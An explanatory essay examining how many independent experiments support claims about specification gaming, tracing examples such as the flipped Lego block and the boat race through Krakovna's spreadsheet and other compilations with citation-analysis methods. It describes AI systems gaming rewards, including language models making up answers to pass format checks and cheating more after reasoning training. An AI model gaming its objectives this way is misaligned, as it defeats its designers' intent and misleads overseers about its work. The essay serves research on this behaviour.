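# How many independent experiments stand behind claims about specification gaming

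## What specification gaming is and why the number of sources matters

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective of an AI system without achieving the outcome its designers intended. The wording follows *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post by researchers at the AI company DeepMind. They compare it to a student who copies homework answers to earn the mark without learning the material. Researchers have reported such behaviour in simulated robots, programs that play video games, evolved designs and, more recently, language models that write code.

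Papers, textbooks and talks cite these reports as evidence about how AI systems behave, and many of the citations rely on two compilations. One is a shared spreadsheet of examples kept by Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) is the other, and it collects anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. A story that appears in ten places may therefore come from ten experiments or from only one.

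### Objectives, rewards and fitness

An objective is the written measure of success that a training or search procedure pushes a system to score well on. In reinforcement learning, the system is a program called an agent, which learns by trial and error. At each time step *t*, the agent observes a state *x* and chooses an action *u*, and the reward function returns a number *r*(*x*, *u*). The training algorithm adjusts the agent to maximise the expected sum of these numbers over a whole attempt, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The sum reflects what the designers intended only to the extent that *r* does.

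An evolutionary algorithm copies a population of candidate designs with random changes, scores the copies and breeds the next generation mostly from the high scorers. The scoring rule is called the fitness function. Lehman and colleagues explain that an intuitive fitness function for a legged robot is the distance it walks before it falls.

"Reward hacking" is the common name for specification gaming when the objective is a reward signal. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) note in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* that some writers use the term only for exploits that arise during reinforcement learning, while others apply it to any exploitation of an evaluation, including by a model that has finished training. One theoretical paper circulates under two titles, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) and *Defining and Characterizing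 Reward Gaming*, so a count of papers by title would include it twice.

### The block that the robot arm flipped

A much-repeated example comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* by Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), also at DeepMind. They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another, with 7.5 seconds for each attempt. At first the arm earned a reward only for a finished stack, and it learned nothing on the full task because random movement almost never stacks one brick on another. The researchers then added rewards for intermediate steps, a technique called reward shaping. In the version they settled on, bringing the fingers to the brick earned 0.125, lifting the brick at least three centimetres above the table earned 0.25, and stacking it earned 1.

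Getting these rewards right took several tries. In one failure, the arm held the brick and never stacked it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. In another, the arm flipped the brick over, because the team had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick.

Krakovna and colleagues tell the flipping story in more detail. In their account the reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the block. "Bottom" is ambiguous here, and a commenter on the copy of *Specification gaming* at the forum LessWrong needed a second reading to see that it means one fixed face of the block, and not whichever face happens to be lowest. With that settled, the arithmetic is simple. When the red block stands upright on the table, its bottom face is at height zero. When it sits on the blue block,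 the face is one block up. When it lies upside down on the table, the face is also about one block up. Flipping thus earns roughly what stacking earns, and it takes far less skill. (The commenter also asked why the arm did not put the upturned block on top of the blue one, which would have scored higher still. The likely answer is that training settled on the easier trick.)

The two accounts differ slightly. Popov and colleagues describe the flip in a single clause, attribute it to a reward for grasping, and never mention a bottom face. The extra detail may come from the video accompanying their paper or from the researchers themselves. In both accounts, though, the arm did what the reward function rewarded but not what the designers wanted.

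### Three claims that rest on the same examples

Writers use cases like the flipped block to support at least three claims: that specification gaming can happen, that it is common, and that it will persist as AI systems become more capable. These claims need different evidence, so a case that settles one may give very little support to the others.

One sound case is enough to show that specification gaming can happen. A case is sound if somebody ran the experiment, the behaviour occurred, and it scored well on the objective as written without achieving the purpose of the task. The flipped block qualifies because the people who ran the experiment reported it, named the cause and published footage.

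To show that specification gaming is common, we need to know how many agents did it and out of how many. Popov and colleagues report that their finished controllers completed the full stacking task in 95.5% of tests from 1,000 random starting positions, but they don't say how many agents they trained or how many of those learned to flip the brick. They had no reason to count the flips, which were a bug they ran into while working on stacking.

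The compilations have the same gap on a larger scale. Krakovna and colleagues call gaming behaviours "common" and say they have collected around 60 examples. That would be a lot among 600 projects but very few among 600,000, and nobody knows which is nearer the truth, because researchers seldom write up the runs in which nothing odd happened. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and describe the result as a "greatest hits" collection, yet they present its diversity as a sign of how common such surprises are. Some of the 32 concern evolved solutions that were better than expected or that resembled something in biology, which is not gaming. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel that covers machine learning more widely, likewise concludes from 26 anecdotes that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI. That may well be true, but even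 a long collection of striking stories cannot show it, because the collectors went looking for them.

Some studies have a known number of trials. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) covers 15,247 training episodes in 15 environments. Its automatic detectors have a precision of 78.4%, so about one alarm in five is false, and a recall of 81.7%, so they miss a little under a fifth of the real cases. An analyst can adjust a rate for errors of known size, but not for an unknown number of trials.

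Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings in which a language model can score well by doing something unintended. In one of them, the model has to answer a set of tasks, but the file that should describe one task is empty. If the model does not flag the problem and makes up an answer that passes the format check, the researchers count it as gaming. This gives an actual rate of gaming, but only for situations the researchers designed to offer a loophole. They cite the DeepMind post for the broader claim that gaming is common among agents in training.

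Persistence is harder to establish because it concerns systems that do not exist yet. One kind of evidence that can support it is a mechanism, meaning a reason to expect gaming to survive improvements in the technology. Krakovna and colleagues argue that when an objective is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a weaker one would have missed. Better algorithms would then make careless specification riskier. This argument is weaker if designers improve too, as they can. Krakovna and colleagues say that the ability to specify tasks has to keep pace with agents' ability to find novel solutions, but they leave open whether it will.

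The other kind of evidence is a trend across increasingly capable systems. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning, and found that the rate of gaming rose by 32% to 170% in relative terms. That finding is about a training method, and capability in general may behave differently. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds mixed results on capability. Two of the studies it lists found that more capable models generally cheat more, though each found an exception in one developer's models. Another found that more capable models cheat less overall. Gaming could persist even if its rate stayed flat or fell slowly.

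### Ten papers and one experiment

People who argue from the compilations often rely on the number of examples in them. A critic can answer a single example by saying the designers should have closed that loophole, but that reply is much less convincing against fifty examples. The strength of this argument depends on the fifty examples being separate cases.

Suppose that ten papers claim that AI systems game their objectives, that each cites the flipped block, and that one in ten reports of such experiments is wrong in a way that matters, perhaps because the observer misread a video or a fault in the simulator produced the effect. If the ten papers rested on ten separate experiments with unrelated errors, the chance that all ten were wrong would be 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. Because they all rest on one experiment, the chance is one in ten, the same as when only the first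 paper had been published. The other nine papers show that their authors found the example persuasive, but they add no observations.

This does little to weaken the claim that gaming can happen, because one sound experiment is enough to prove it and a doubtful reader can check that experiment. If each experiment has a one in ten chance of being wrong, a second independent one cuts the chance that both are wrong to one in a hundred, and further cases hardly matter.

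Counting one case several times, however, inflates a rate by the same factor. Suppose the ten papers were the only reports of gaming from 200 projects. If we counted them as ten cases, we would estimate that 5% of projects run into gaming. Because they all describe one case, the estimate should be 0.5%.

Duplication can also occur among real, separate trials that resemble one another. A thousand episodes in a single environment share one reward function, and if that function can be gamed, gaming may occur in most of the episodes. Statisticians account for this by calculating an effective sample size, in which *n* trials in groups of *m* carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent trials, where *ρ*, between 0 and 1, measures how alike the outcomes within a group are. If we assume that the 15,247 episodes above divide evenly among the 15 environments, they are equivalent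 to about 30 independent trials for an illustrative *ρ* of 0.5, and about 150 for an illustrative *ρ* of 0.1. For questions such as how often reward functions can be gamed, the number of environments matters far more than the number of episodes.

Publication dates can also mislead readers about whether a behaviour persists. If papers from 2018, 2020, 2023 and 2026 all cite the flipped block, a reader who goes by those dates would conclude that the behaviour has lasted for years, although the observation comes from one project that reported in 2017. Separate observations on systems of different capability are needed to show a trend. The argument from mechanism also requires varied evidence, because a mechanism seen only in one laboratory's simulator, with one algorithm, may be a quirk of that simulator.

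Counting citations can also understate the evidence, because one citation can cover several experiments. Rogero opens his review with three older examples: a boat that circles to collect bonuses instead of finishing its race, a robot hand that appears to grasp a ball by hovering in front of it, and a simulated body that slides along the ground instead of walking. He supports all three with one footnote to the DeepMind post, in which Krakovna and colleagues credit them to three different sources, published in 2016, 2017 and 2019.

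### Whether anyone has already counted

A limited search up to early October 2026 found no published census that traces the stock examples of specification gaming to their primary sources and merges the duplicates. The search could have missed one, and an unpublished one may well exist.

Several projects come close to tracing where stories of specification gaming began. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, combines records from eleven public datasets in a common format, but its purpose is to test detectors. Dharna and colleagues list a source for each of their 26 anecdotes, 16 of which the scientists involved recounted for the first time, but the list covers only their own collection.

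The closest precedent for tracing these claims to their sources covers a single story, which is not on the usual lists. In the story, a neural network trained to recognise tanks in photographs turned out to have learned to tell the time of day, or the weather, instead. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the essayist Gwern Branwen collected many versions from books, papers and internet forums and concluded that the event probably never happened. The AI Incident Database nevertheless has an incident entry for the tank classifier, and *Report 422*, filed under that entry, is a copy of his essay.

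There is some testimony on the other side in the LessWrong discussion of *Machine learning and unintended consequences*. It includes the recollection of someone who attended a talk about such a network and pointed out that the picture with tanks was taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day. By that account, though, the idea that the network had only learned brightness was a suggestion from the audience, not a test result.

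## How a claim is traced back to an experiment

Branwen searched for the experiment behind a single story. Doing the same for dozens of examples takes a fixed procedure, because the final count depends on many small decisions and a reader should be able to check each one. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Copy out the claim together with its citation. Note whether the author uses the example to show that gaming can happen, that it is common, or that it will persist.
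2. Mark the citation as specific or collective. A specific citation supports one named example, such as the flipped block. A collective citation supports a general claim by pointing to a whole compilation. It gives the tracer no single chain to follow, so it counts as one use of the compilation and not as a use of every experiment in it.
3. Follow a specific citation to the document it names, then to the document cited there, and so on to the earliest one that describes the behaviour. That document is the first record. Those in between are relays, which repeat the example without adding an observation.
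4. Note who observed the behaviour and how they recorded it: on video, in a log, as a measurement, or from memory years later. A first record is a primary source if it comes directly from someone who ran the experiment or saw its output.
5. Give each example four keys, for the document, the experiment, the system and the team.
6. Merge examples that share a key, by a rule written down in advance.
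7. Report the count at each level of merging.

Steps 1 and 3 require the tracer to open every document, because a reference list shows only that one text cites another. Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, examined 613 articles that cite three publications written to expose scientific myths. Of these, 468 affirmed the myth, 105 were neutral, and 40 took a negative stance.

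Citations also fail when the cited work does not support the claim. *MyCites*, a proposal for reporting inaccurate citations, mentions a check of 306 citations in ecology, in which 7.2% of the cited articles gave the claim no support. In psychology, *Telephone Games* reports that 9.5% of a sample of 3,347 claims completely mischaracterised earlier findings. These rates are low for a single citation, but the chance of a failure grows along a chain of citations. If each citation failed independently at the ecology rate, about a fifth of three-citation chains would contain at least one failure.

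### Where a chain ends

A chain of citations can be unbroken and still not lead to anyone who observed what is claimed. *Academic urban legends* (Rekdal, 2014) follows one such chain about spinach. *Popeye was wrong. Or was he right?* (Lusk) reproduces the sentence that started the search, which K. Sune Larsson published in a medical journal in 1995. Larsson wrote that spinach's reputation for iron was a myth from the 1930s, caused by a misplaced decimal point that had multiplied the true value by ten. He cited a 1981 article by Hamblin.

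Rekdal checked Hamblin's article and found a different account. As the Chartered College of Teaching's *This is the new myth* summarises it, Hamblin dated the decimal error to the 1890s and its discovery to the 1930s, credited other scientists with the discovery, and gave no further references. The citations therefore end with an author who neither measured the iron nor found the mistake. Rekdal also reports that Sutton had argued in 2010 for different causes, such as contamination or confusion of fresh spinach with dried. According to Inside Higher Ed, there is no evidence that the decimal error happened. Larsson and Hamblin both thought they were correcting a myth, so corrections need to be traced as much as the claims they correct.

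Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024), in *Scientific telephone*, similarly found no measurement behind an estimate of how much of the Earth lichens cover. They found the estimate in 76 academic articles, which other works had cited 4,125 times in total, and traced it to one 1987 publication that was not peer-reviewed and gave no evidence for the number. The estimate therefore has 76 sources if we count articles, one if we count first records, and none if we count measurements.

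### The experiment paper and the first record

In AI research, the experiment paper and the first record are often different documents. The experiment paper is the publication that reports the experiment in which the behaviour occurred, whether or not it mentions the behaviour. Suppose an engineer sees an agent exploit its reward, corrects the reward, and publishes a paper about the corrected agent. She later describes the exploit in a talk or a blog post. An author who wants a respectable reference may then cite the peer-reviewed paper, and a reader who looks it up will find nothing about the exploit.

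Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, uses the term "dead end citation" for a citation to a paper that does not address the claim. In the medical literature he studied, 27 papers made a claim about the order in which certain abnormalities appear in diseased muscle. They supported it with 37 citations, 9 of which led to papers that did not address the order. He also found 17 citations that presented conference abstracts as full papers.

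Confusing the experiment paper with an eyewitness's recollection can lead to errors. A tracer may assume that an anecdote was peer reviewed when the review covered only the finished system. She may also dismiss an episode that an eyewitness described elsewhere because the experiment paper doesn't mention the exploit. The dates can differ too, since a recollection may appear years after the experiment.

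A separate entry for each document avoids this, and sometimes each detail needs its own entry too. For example, the paper by Popov and colleagues is a primary source for the flipped brick but not for the detail about its bottom face, so that detail needs a separate first record.

### A quarter of a million paths to four papers

Greenberg's dead ends came from a much larger trace, which remains a useful model. He traced the claim that beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, is produced in the muscle fibres of patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, and injures them. He screened 766 papers and found 242 that discussed the relevant molecules. From these he copied every statement about the claim, along with the 675 citations attached to those statements. He sorted the papers by whether they contained data on the claim, and the citations by whether they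 supported it, criticised it or did neither. A second investigator checked the extraction for 17% of the papers, including every paper with primary data.

Of the ten most authoritative papers in this network, only four had data on whether the molecules were present in patients' muscle. All four came from one laboratory. Two of them probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other, so the belief rested mainly on four papers but probably only three sets of data.

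Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of these, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients. They reported no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers.

The claim's apparent support had meanwhile grown enormously. By 2007 the 636 supportive citations formed 220,553 citation paths, a path being any chain of citations from one paper to another. Paths multiply quickly: if ten papers cite one review, and the review cites four papers with data, then 14 citations produce 40 routes from the ten papers to the data. In Greenberg's network 63% of all paths ran through a single review, and 95% ran through four reviews by one research group. For randomly selected papers the corresponding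 shares were 2% and 8%. (That is a lenient comparison, since any popular review will carry more paths than an average paper.)

A review or compilation in this position is a hub. It can save later authors a lot of searching, but whatever its compilers omit or get wrong reaches everyone who relies on it. Greenberg found that no review mentioned the critical data. Someone tracing an example of gaming therefore has to search back to the first record and then forward from it, in case a later author reran the experiment or explained the behaviour differently.

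### What copied misprints reveal

Hubs matter less if authors who find an example in one go on to read the original. Repeated misprints in citations can be used to estimate how many do. An author who copies a reference from another paper's list also copies any misprint in it, while one who works from the original will usually get the reference right or make a new mistake.

*Read before you cite!*, by Simkin and Roychowdhury, uses repeated misprints to estimate what share of citers consulted the original paper. Among about 4,300 citations of a well-known physics paper, Simkin and Roychowdhury found 196 with misprints, but only 45 distinct misprints. One wrong page number appeared 78 times. If *T* is the total number of misprints and *D* the number of distinct ones, then *T* − *D* citers copied somebody else's mistake. Assuming that the other *D* citers consulted the original, the share who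 did so is *R* ≈ *D*/*T* = 45/196, or about 23%.

That assumption is generous, because people who copy references make new misprints as well. With *N* for the number of citations, a model that allows for this gives

*R* = (*D*/*T*) × (*N* − *T*)/(*N* − *D*),

which comes to 22%. A further correction, for the limited time the misprints have had to spread, lowers the figure to 17%. In *Theory of citing* (2011), Simkin and Roychowdhury extended the analysis to twelve papers. The formula above gave values of *R* from 11% to 58%, and they concluded that authors copy about 70–90% of scientific citations from other papers' reference lists.

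A copied reference doesn't prove that the paper went unread, because an author may read a paper carefully and still take the reference from a colleague's list. Simkin and Roychowdhury think this is rare, but they concede that the link between copying and not reading "cannot be rigorously proved". Their definition of a reader can also cause the opposite error, because it includes anyone who took the reference from a reliable database without opening the paper.

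The chance of accidentally repeating a misprint in a four-digit page number is higher than their estimate of one in 10,000. Getting one digit wrong in a four-digit number can produce only 36 different misprints, and some of those are much easier to type than others.

Specht, in *Mutations of citations*, showed how uneven the errors are, using a 1970 paper by Uli Laemmli that starts on page 680 of its volume of *Nature*. Other authors have cited it an estimated 200,000 times, and Specht found more than 600 variants of the reference. One unusual variant appeared 11 times from 1983 onwards, often in papers that cite one another, which suggests that it passed from author to author. In a follow-up, *Citation mutation, revisited* (2010), Specht compared three wrong page numbers:

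- Page 777 appears in a few closely related articles that cite each other, so the authors most likely copied it.
- Page 681 is scattered across disciplines, as one would expect if many people made the same typing slip independently.
- Page 685 rose from fewer than five cases a year in the early 1990s to about 600. Most of the articles concerned actually print the correct page, so the mistake lies in the citation database.

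Counting all three as copying would badly overestimate the amount of copying. Authors who repeat their own misprint across papers also inflate the estimate.

*Stochastic modeling of citation slips* defines *R* as the chance that a citer consults the original after finding it in another paper's reference list. *R* is sometimes confused with the share of all citers who read the original. That share is higher because some citers find the original directly, especially while few others have cited it. With *R* at 20%, a paper with ten citations would have about four readers among its citers.

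These objections make the percentages unreliable, but there is still evidence of copying. If all 36 one-digit misprints were equally likely, 196 independent mistakes would produce each of them five or six times, but one appeared 78 times. Citations to retracted articles provide similar evidence that doesn't depend on misprints. Woo and Walsh, in *On the shoulders of fallen giants*, studied citations to 2,123 retracted articles and found that 38–44% came after the retraction. Some of those will have come from papers already in press, but citations made after retraction were more likely to come from authors in distant fields, particularly when the retracted article had appeared in a high-status journal. Woo and Walsh take this to suggest that some authors choose references by surface cues, perhaps without reading them.

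Few examples of specification gaming are cited often enough for misprint statistics, but the same reasoning applies to errors in how they are described. If two textbooks give the flipped block the same wrong colour, one probably copied from the other or both used the same intermediate source. Specht's comparison shows that a shared mistake is good evidence of copying only if people would be unlikely to make it independently.

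Such clues matter because an author can unintentionally hide that a claim reached them through an intermediary. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* describes authors who learn of a work from an intermediary and cite only the original. In a citation database, they look the same as authors who found the original on their own, so the number of citations to a hub is only a lower bound on its influence.

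### Merging duplicates and counting what is left

Once the tracer has the first records, she has to decide which describe the same experiment. Suppose a laboratory trains a simulated walker that learns to fall forward instead of walking, and describes this in a paper and again in a blog post. The laboratory then changes the reward, the walker starts to somersault, and a second paper reports the result. Another laboratory downloads the simulator, trains its own walker with the new reward, and reports the same somersault. A compilation that lists every account would have four entries.

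The four entries come from four different documents, so merging by document removes none of them. The documents describe only three experiments, because the first paper and the blog post are about the same training runs. Two teams carried out the three experiments, all on one system, the simulated walker. The number of teams can be larger or smaller than the number of systems, since one team can build many systems and many teams can use the same one.

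The number of independent cases depends on which error a reader suspects. If she suspects a fault in the simulator, there is only one, because every walker ran in the same simulator. If she suspects that the observers misread what they saw, there are two. Reporting the count at every level lets her choose which to use, whereas a single total hides the fact that someone else chose for her.

The merging rule must settle borderline cases in advance, including whether a changed reward makes a new experiment (here it does) and whether two groups at a large company are one team or two. The groups could, for instance, count as one team if their papers share an author. Some first records will be too vague to show whether two stories describe the same training run. The tracer can then give a range, counting the stories as one experiment for the lower figure and as two for the upper.

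### Measuring the overlap between lists

An example that appears in three compilations can also look like three examples. Medical researchers face the same problem in overviews, which are reviews of reviews. In *Managing overlap of primary study results across systematic reviews*, Lunny, Pieper and colleagues (2021) warn that this repetition makes results look more precise than they are.

Pieper, Antoine and colleagues (2014) proposed a measure of this repetition, the corrected covered area, in *Systematic review finds overlapping reviews were not mentioned in every other overview*. The measure starts from a table with a row for each distinct study and a column for each review. Here is an invented example with three lists and six experiments.

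| Experiment | List A | List B | List C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × | × | × |
| 2 | × | × | |
| 3 | × | × | |
| 4 | × | | |
| 5 | × | | |
| 6 | | | × |

Let *N* be the number of inclusions (the crosses), *r* the number of distinct studies and *c* the number of reviews. The corrected covered area is

(*N* − *r*) / (*rc* − *r*).

The first cross in each row isn't a repeat, so the formula subtracts *r* from the number of crosses in the numerator and the number of cells in the denominator. The result is the share of possible repeats that occurred. It is 0% when no study appears twice and 100% when all the lists are identical. In the example, 10 inclusions, 6 distinct experiments and 3 lists give (10 − 6)/(18 − 6) = 4/12, or 33%.

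Pieper and colleagues class overlap above 15% as very high. Across 60 medical overviews, they found a median of 4.0% and a maximum of 70.4%. Only 32 of the 60 mentioned overlap. Bracchiglione, Meza and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of matrix-construction assumptions on quantitative overlap assessment in overviews*, call the cut-offs arbitrary. They built the table in sixteen ways for each of seven overviews, and each overview's result varied by between 1.2 and 13.5 percentage points.

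The invented lists show how such shifts happen. Suppose the compiler finished list B before anyone ran experiments 5 and 6. The list could not have included them, so Bracchiglione and colleagues would subtract those two empty cells from the denominator, and the overlap would rise to 4/10, or 40%.

The choice of key matters even more. If lists A and B cite different documents for experiment 2, and again for experiment 3, a table with one row per document has eight rows instead of six. The calculated overlap then drops to (10 − 8)/(24 − 8), or 12.5%, although the experiments are the same. Pieper and colleagues counted publications, and they acknowledge that this probably made them underestimate the true overlap.

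A single percentage for all the lists can also hide a close relationship between two of them. Applied to pairs, the formula gives 60% for lists A and B, 25% for B and C, and 17% for A and C. Even 60% does not show whether one compiler copied from the other or both found the same experiments independently. The number of distinct experiments, *r*, is six throughout, and the tracer still has to check whether those six share a system or a team.

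### What a trace leaves open

A perfect trace identifies who first reported a behaviour, but that person may have been wrong. Greenberg states that he did no experiments to test the claim about beta amyloid. His citation network showed that the claim's authority came from selective citation, and the biology remained a question for the laboratory. Similarly, to learn whether the person who first reported a gaming example interpreted the behaviour correctly, somebody has to inspect the footage or the code, or run the experiment again. A broken chain of citations doesn't disprove a claim either, because a careless author can attach a bad reference to a true story.

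A trace also cannot recover what nobody wrote down. *On the exoneration of Dr. William H. Stewart* traces a famous remark attributed to Stewart, that medicine had conquered infectious disease, to people who repeated it aloud at second hand more than two decades after the supposed speech. Nobody has found a transcript. The article concludes that Stewart never promoted the idea, but a missing transcript alone cannot establish that.

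Unpublished cases are probably the larger gap in the record of specification gaming. An engineer who notices an exploit and corrects the reward the same day has little reason to publish anything about it. Because tracing starts from published claims, it can remove duplicates from the known cases but cannot estimate how many cases went unpublished.

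## How the DeepMind spreadsheet was assembled

Anyone tracing claims about specification gaming back to experiments can start with the dozens of published claims in one shared spreadsheet. Victoria Krakovna announced it in April 2018 and built it largely from lists that other people had already made. It is only loosely a DeepMind spreadsheet, since she announced it on her personal blog and most of the entries came from outside the company.

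### The lists that came first

One of the earlier lists was *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, a forum post by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on the risks of AI. It described six cases. A program paused Tetris so that it would never lose. A simulated cyclist rode in tiny circles because its designers rewarded progress towards the goal and did not penalise riding away from it. A soccer robot, rewarded for touching the ball, stayed next to it and vibrated. In Eurisko, a program from the 1980s that invented its own rules of thumb, one rule listed itself as the creator of the most valued rules. Spaceships in the video game *Elite Dangerous* appeared with weapons that nobody had designed. Software that judged gender from photographs of irises may have relied on mascara.

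A commenter checked these six cases and objected to two. The commenter thought the iris software reflected biased data. The weapons came from a networking bug, which one of the game's programmers had explained, and none of the coverage claimed that the ships had learned to exploit it.

Gwern Branwen's list grew out of his search for the tank classifier. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* has a section of alternative examples that writers can use in place of the legend, and AI Futures' *An AI System Does Not Always Do as We Intended* does this. The essay also leaves out a well-known classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture, because researchers had deliberately trained it on bad data. Instead, it uses the iris software and a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the purple marks doctors draw beside suspicious lesions. Armstrong's commenter had rejected one of these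 examples. Both judgements are reasonable, because the essay is about AI that does something unintended, and biased data can cause that.

Two more lists date from February 2018. Alex Irpan's *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018) is an essay that illustrates the weaknesses of reinforcement learning with many failures. Irpan warned that he drew mostly on work from Berkeley, Google Brain, DeepMind and OpenAI, because he saw that work most often. In June he added a note asking anyone citing an example to cite the paper it came from instead of his essay. AI Impacts' *Examples of AI systems producing unconventional solutions* (2018) was broader and included any unexpected solution, even those that came from successful optimisation. AI Impacts called the list highly incomplete.

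Simonite (2018) reported in Wired that Catherine Olsson, a Google researcher who contributed to Krakovna's list, also kept a "private zoo of AI bugs". The digital-evolution paper by Lehman and colleagues, in which researchers recount surprises from their own experiments, appeared in March 2018, a few weeks before Krakovna's announcement.

### One master list and a public form

Krakovna made a master list because the examples were scattered across several places (*Specification gaming examples in AI*, 2018). She wanted it to be a comprehensive, up-to-date resource for AI safety research and discussion. The list began with 30 examples, and anyone could submit more through a public form.

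Krakovna included a behaviour only if it was clearly a hack, and not just a suboptimal solution. A simulated robot that walks slowly has found a poor solution, while one that earns its speed score by growing tall and falling over has found a hack. She also left out behaviour that was merely surprising. She conceded that the category is somewhat vague. In the 2020 DeepMind post, she and her colleagues place the flipped Lego block at one end of a spectrum and Move 37, which AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and which surprised Go experts, at the other. They admit that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart, so Krakovna has to judge each submission to the list.

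She credits the earlier compilers and the people who used the form with the hard work of finding and summarising the examples. She put the entries into a common format, shortened or clarified some of the summaries, and decided which examples fitted the definition. When the list had about 50 entries, she estimated that she had spent around ten hours on it. That is about twelve minutes an entry, which leaves little time to check the experiment behind each one.

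Wired covered the list in August 2018, and technology blogs followed in November. The attention brought in more submissions through the form, which eventually added 20 examples to the original 30. Krakovna found the growing total useful for outreach, because 50 examples are harder to explain away than one.

She also used the list in research to separate two kinds of failure, both of which appear in the spreadsheet. In the boat race, the designers chose a score that the agent could satisfy by going in circles, so it gamed the design of the objective. In the Atari game Qbert, an agent found a bug that made the platforms blink and gave it close to a million points, so the fault was in how the objective was implemented. She counts the second kind as reward tampering.

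The DeepMind post of April 2020 made this material easy to cite in academic papers, because it has nine named authors, a fixed date and a company behind it. A spreadsheet is awkward to cite and can change without notice. The post presents four cases with their sources: the Lego block, the boat race, the robot hand and the sliding walker. Readers have to open the spreadsheet for the rest of the "around 60 examples". In the copy of the post kept by Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, the phrase "existing lists" links to the digital-evolution paper and to Branwen's page. A paper that cites the post for the general claim may therefore rely on three layers of compilation.

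At least one earlier compiler began sending readers to Krakovna's centralised list. Armstrong later added a note linking to it at the top of his second post, *The many ways AIs behave badly*, which is about the digital-evolution paper. The list is still in use. LessWrong posts were still linking to Krakovna's announcement in July 2026, and University of Illinois lecture slides from spring 2026 recommend an "entertaining list" of reward hacking in a Google spreadsheet, most likely this one.

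### What the columns record

*Specification Gaming Examples* is a copy of the whole spreadsheet that somebody stored in a code repository in April 2024. It has eight columns: title, description, video or image, authors, original source, a link to that source, "Source / Credit", and a link for the credit. The video or image column has a link in 28 of the 62 rows, so readers can see some of the behaviour in just under half the cases.

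The "Original source" and "Source / Credit" columns are the most useful for tracing an example to its origin. The first names the document the example comes from, and the second names the person or list that brought it to Krakovna. The Lego row, for instance, lists the paper by Popov and colleagues as the original source and Irpan as the credit, which shows that the example reached the spreadsheet through Irpan's essay.

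The "original source" is sometimes the first record of the behaviour, such as a programmer's video of his own creature escaping through the ceiling. In twelve other rows it is an experiment paper, and the credit goes to the digital-evolution paper, which retells the story. Anyone tracing a claim has to open both documents to find out which one describes what happened.

The original-source column can also list a secondhand account. For the vibrating soccer robot, it lists a 1999 paper on reward shaping by Ng and colleagues. But the robot belonged to David Andre and Astro Teller, and the story reached print as a personal communication to Stuart Russell. Similarly, one of the two Eurisko rows has "Lenat, 1983" in the author column, after the scientist who built the program, but its source is a 1984 magazine article by George Johnson.

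### Nearly half the entries came through four earlier compilations

By a fresh count, the April 2024 copy has 62 entries, and 28 of them (45%) came through earlier compilations. Fourteen of the 28 came through the digital-evolution paper. Twelve of those name the paper in the credit column, six of them alongside someone else, such as the writer Janelle Shane. The other two leave the column blank but list the paper as the original source. Ten entries credit Branwen, and eight of those credit no one else. Two credit Irpan, and two credit Armstrong, one of them jointly with Olsson.

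Another 28 entries credit somebody else. Four of these are marked as anonymous form submissions. The form must have brought in more than four, because it had already supplied 20 by the time the list reached 50, so most people who used it are probably credited by name. Seven entries came from three of Krakovna's co-authors on the DeepMind post, including five from Jan Leike. In at least three cases, the person credited had also worked on the system described.

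The remaining six have no credit, and none has an earlier compilation as its source. They include the robot hand and the boat race, which is perhaps the best-known example in the list.

These numbers understate how much the spreadsheet shares with the earlier lists, because the credit column usually names only one source. Five of Armstrong's six cases are in the spreadsheet, but only two are credited to him. The bicycle and the soccer robot are credited to Branwen, and the Tetris program has no credit. Counting the Tetris program, at least 29 entries also appear in an earlier compilation. The column doesn't show who found an example first, or whether Branwen and Armstrong found the bicycle independently.

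The dates in the list reflect when people were collecting examples more than when systems gamed their objectives. The oldest cases are from the early 1980s, but 32 of the 62 entries are dated 2017 to 2019, the years just before and after the list began. None is dated 2020, and only one is dated 2021.

### Papers, videos and a tweet

Sorting the 62 entries by the document named as the original source gives the following.

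| Original source | Entries |
|---|---|
| Paper | 44 |
| Laboratory blog | 5 |
| Video | 3 |
| Press article | 3 |
| Personal blog | 2 |
| Slides | 1 |
| Bug report on GitHub | 1 |
| Project page | 1 |
| Forum comment | 1 |
| Tweet | 1 |

Papers make up 71% of the entries. They include preprints, conference papers and a paper published as a web page, so the figure is not a count of peer-reviewed work. Three of the 44 paper entries name a paper but link to a blog post about it, so sorting by link would leave 41 papers. The table counts each row separately, and both Eurisko rows link to Johnson's article, so the three press entries rest on two articles.

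The less formal sources include a tweet and a bug report. The tweet is by someone who connected a neural network to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, and rewarded it for speed and for not hitting its bumper sensors. The Roomba learned to drive backwards because it has no bumpers at the back. The story reached the spreadsheet through a Tumblr blog, and its row has no video. The bug report is about a simulated robot arm that was supposed to slide a block to a target but moved the table instead. A bug report can be useful evidence because other users of the software can try to reproduce the fault.

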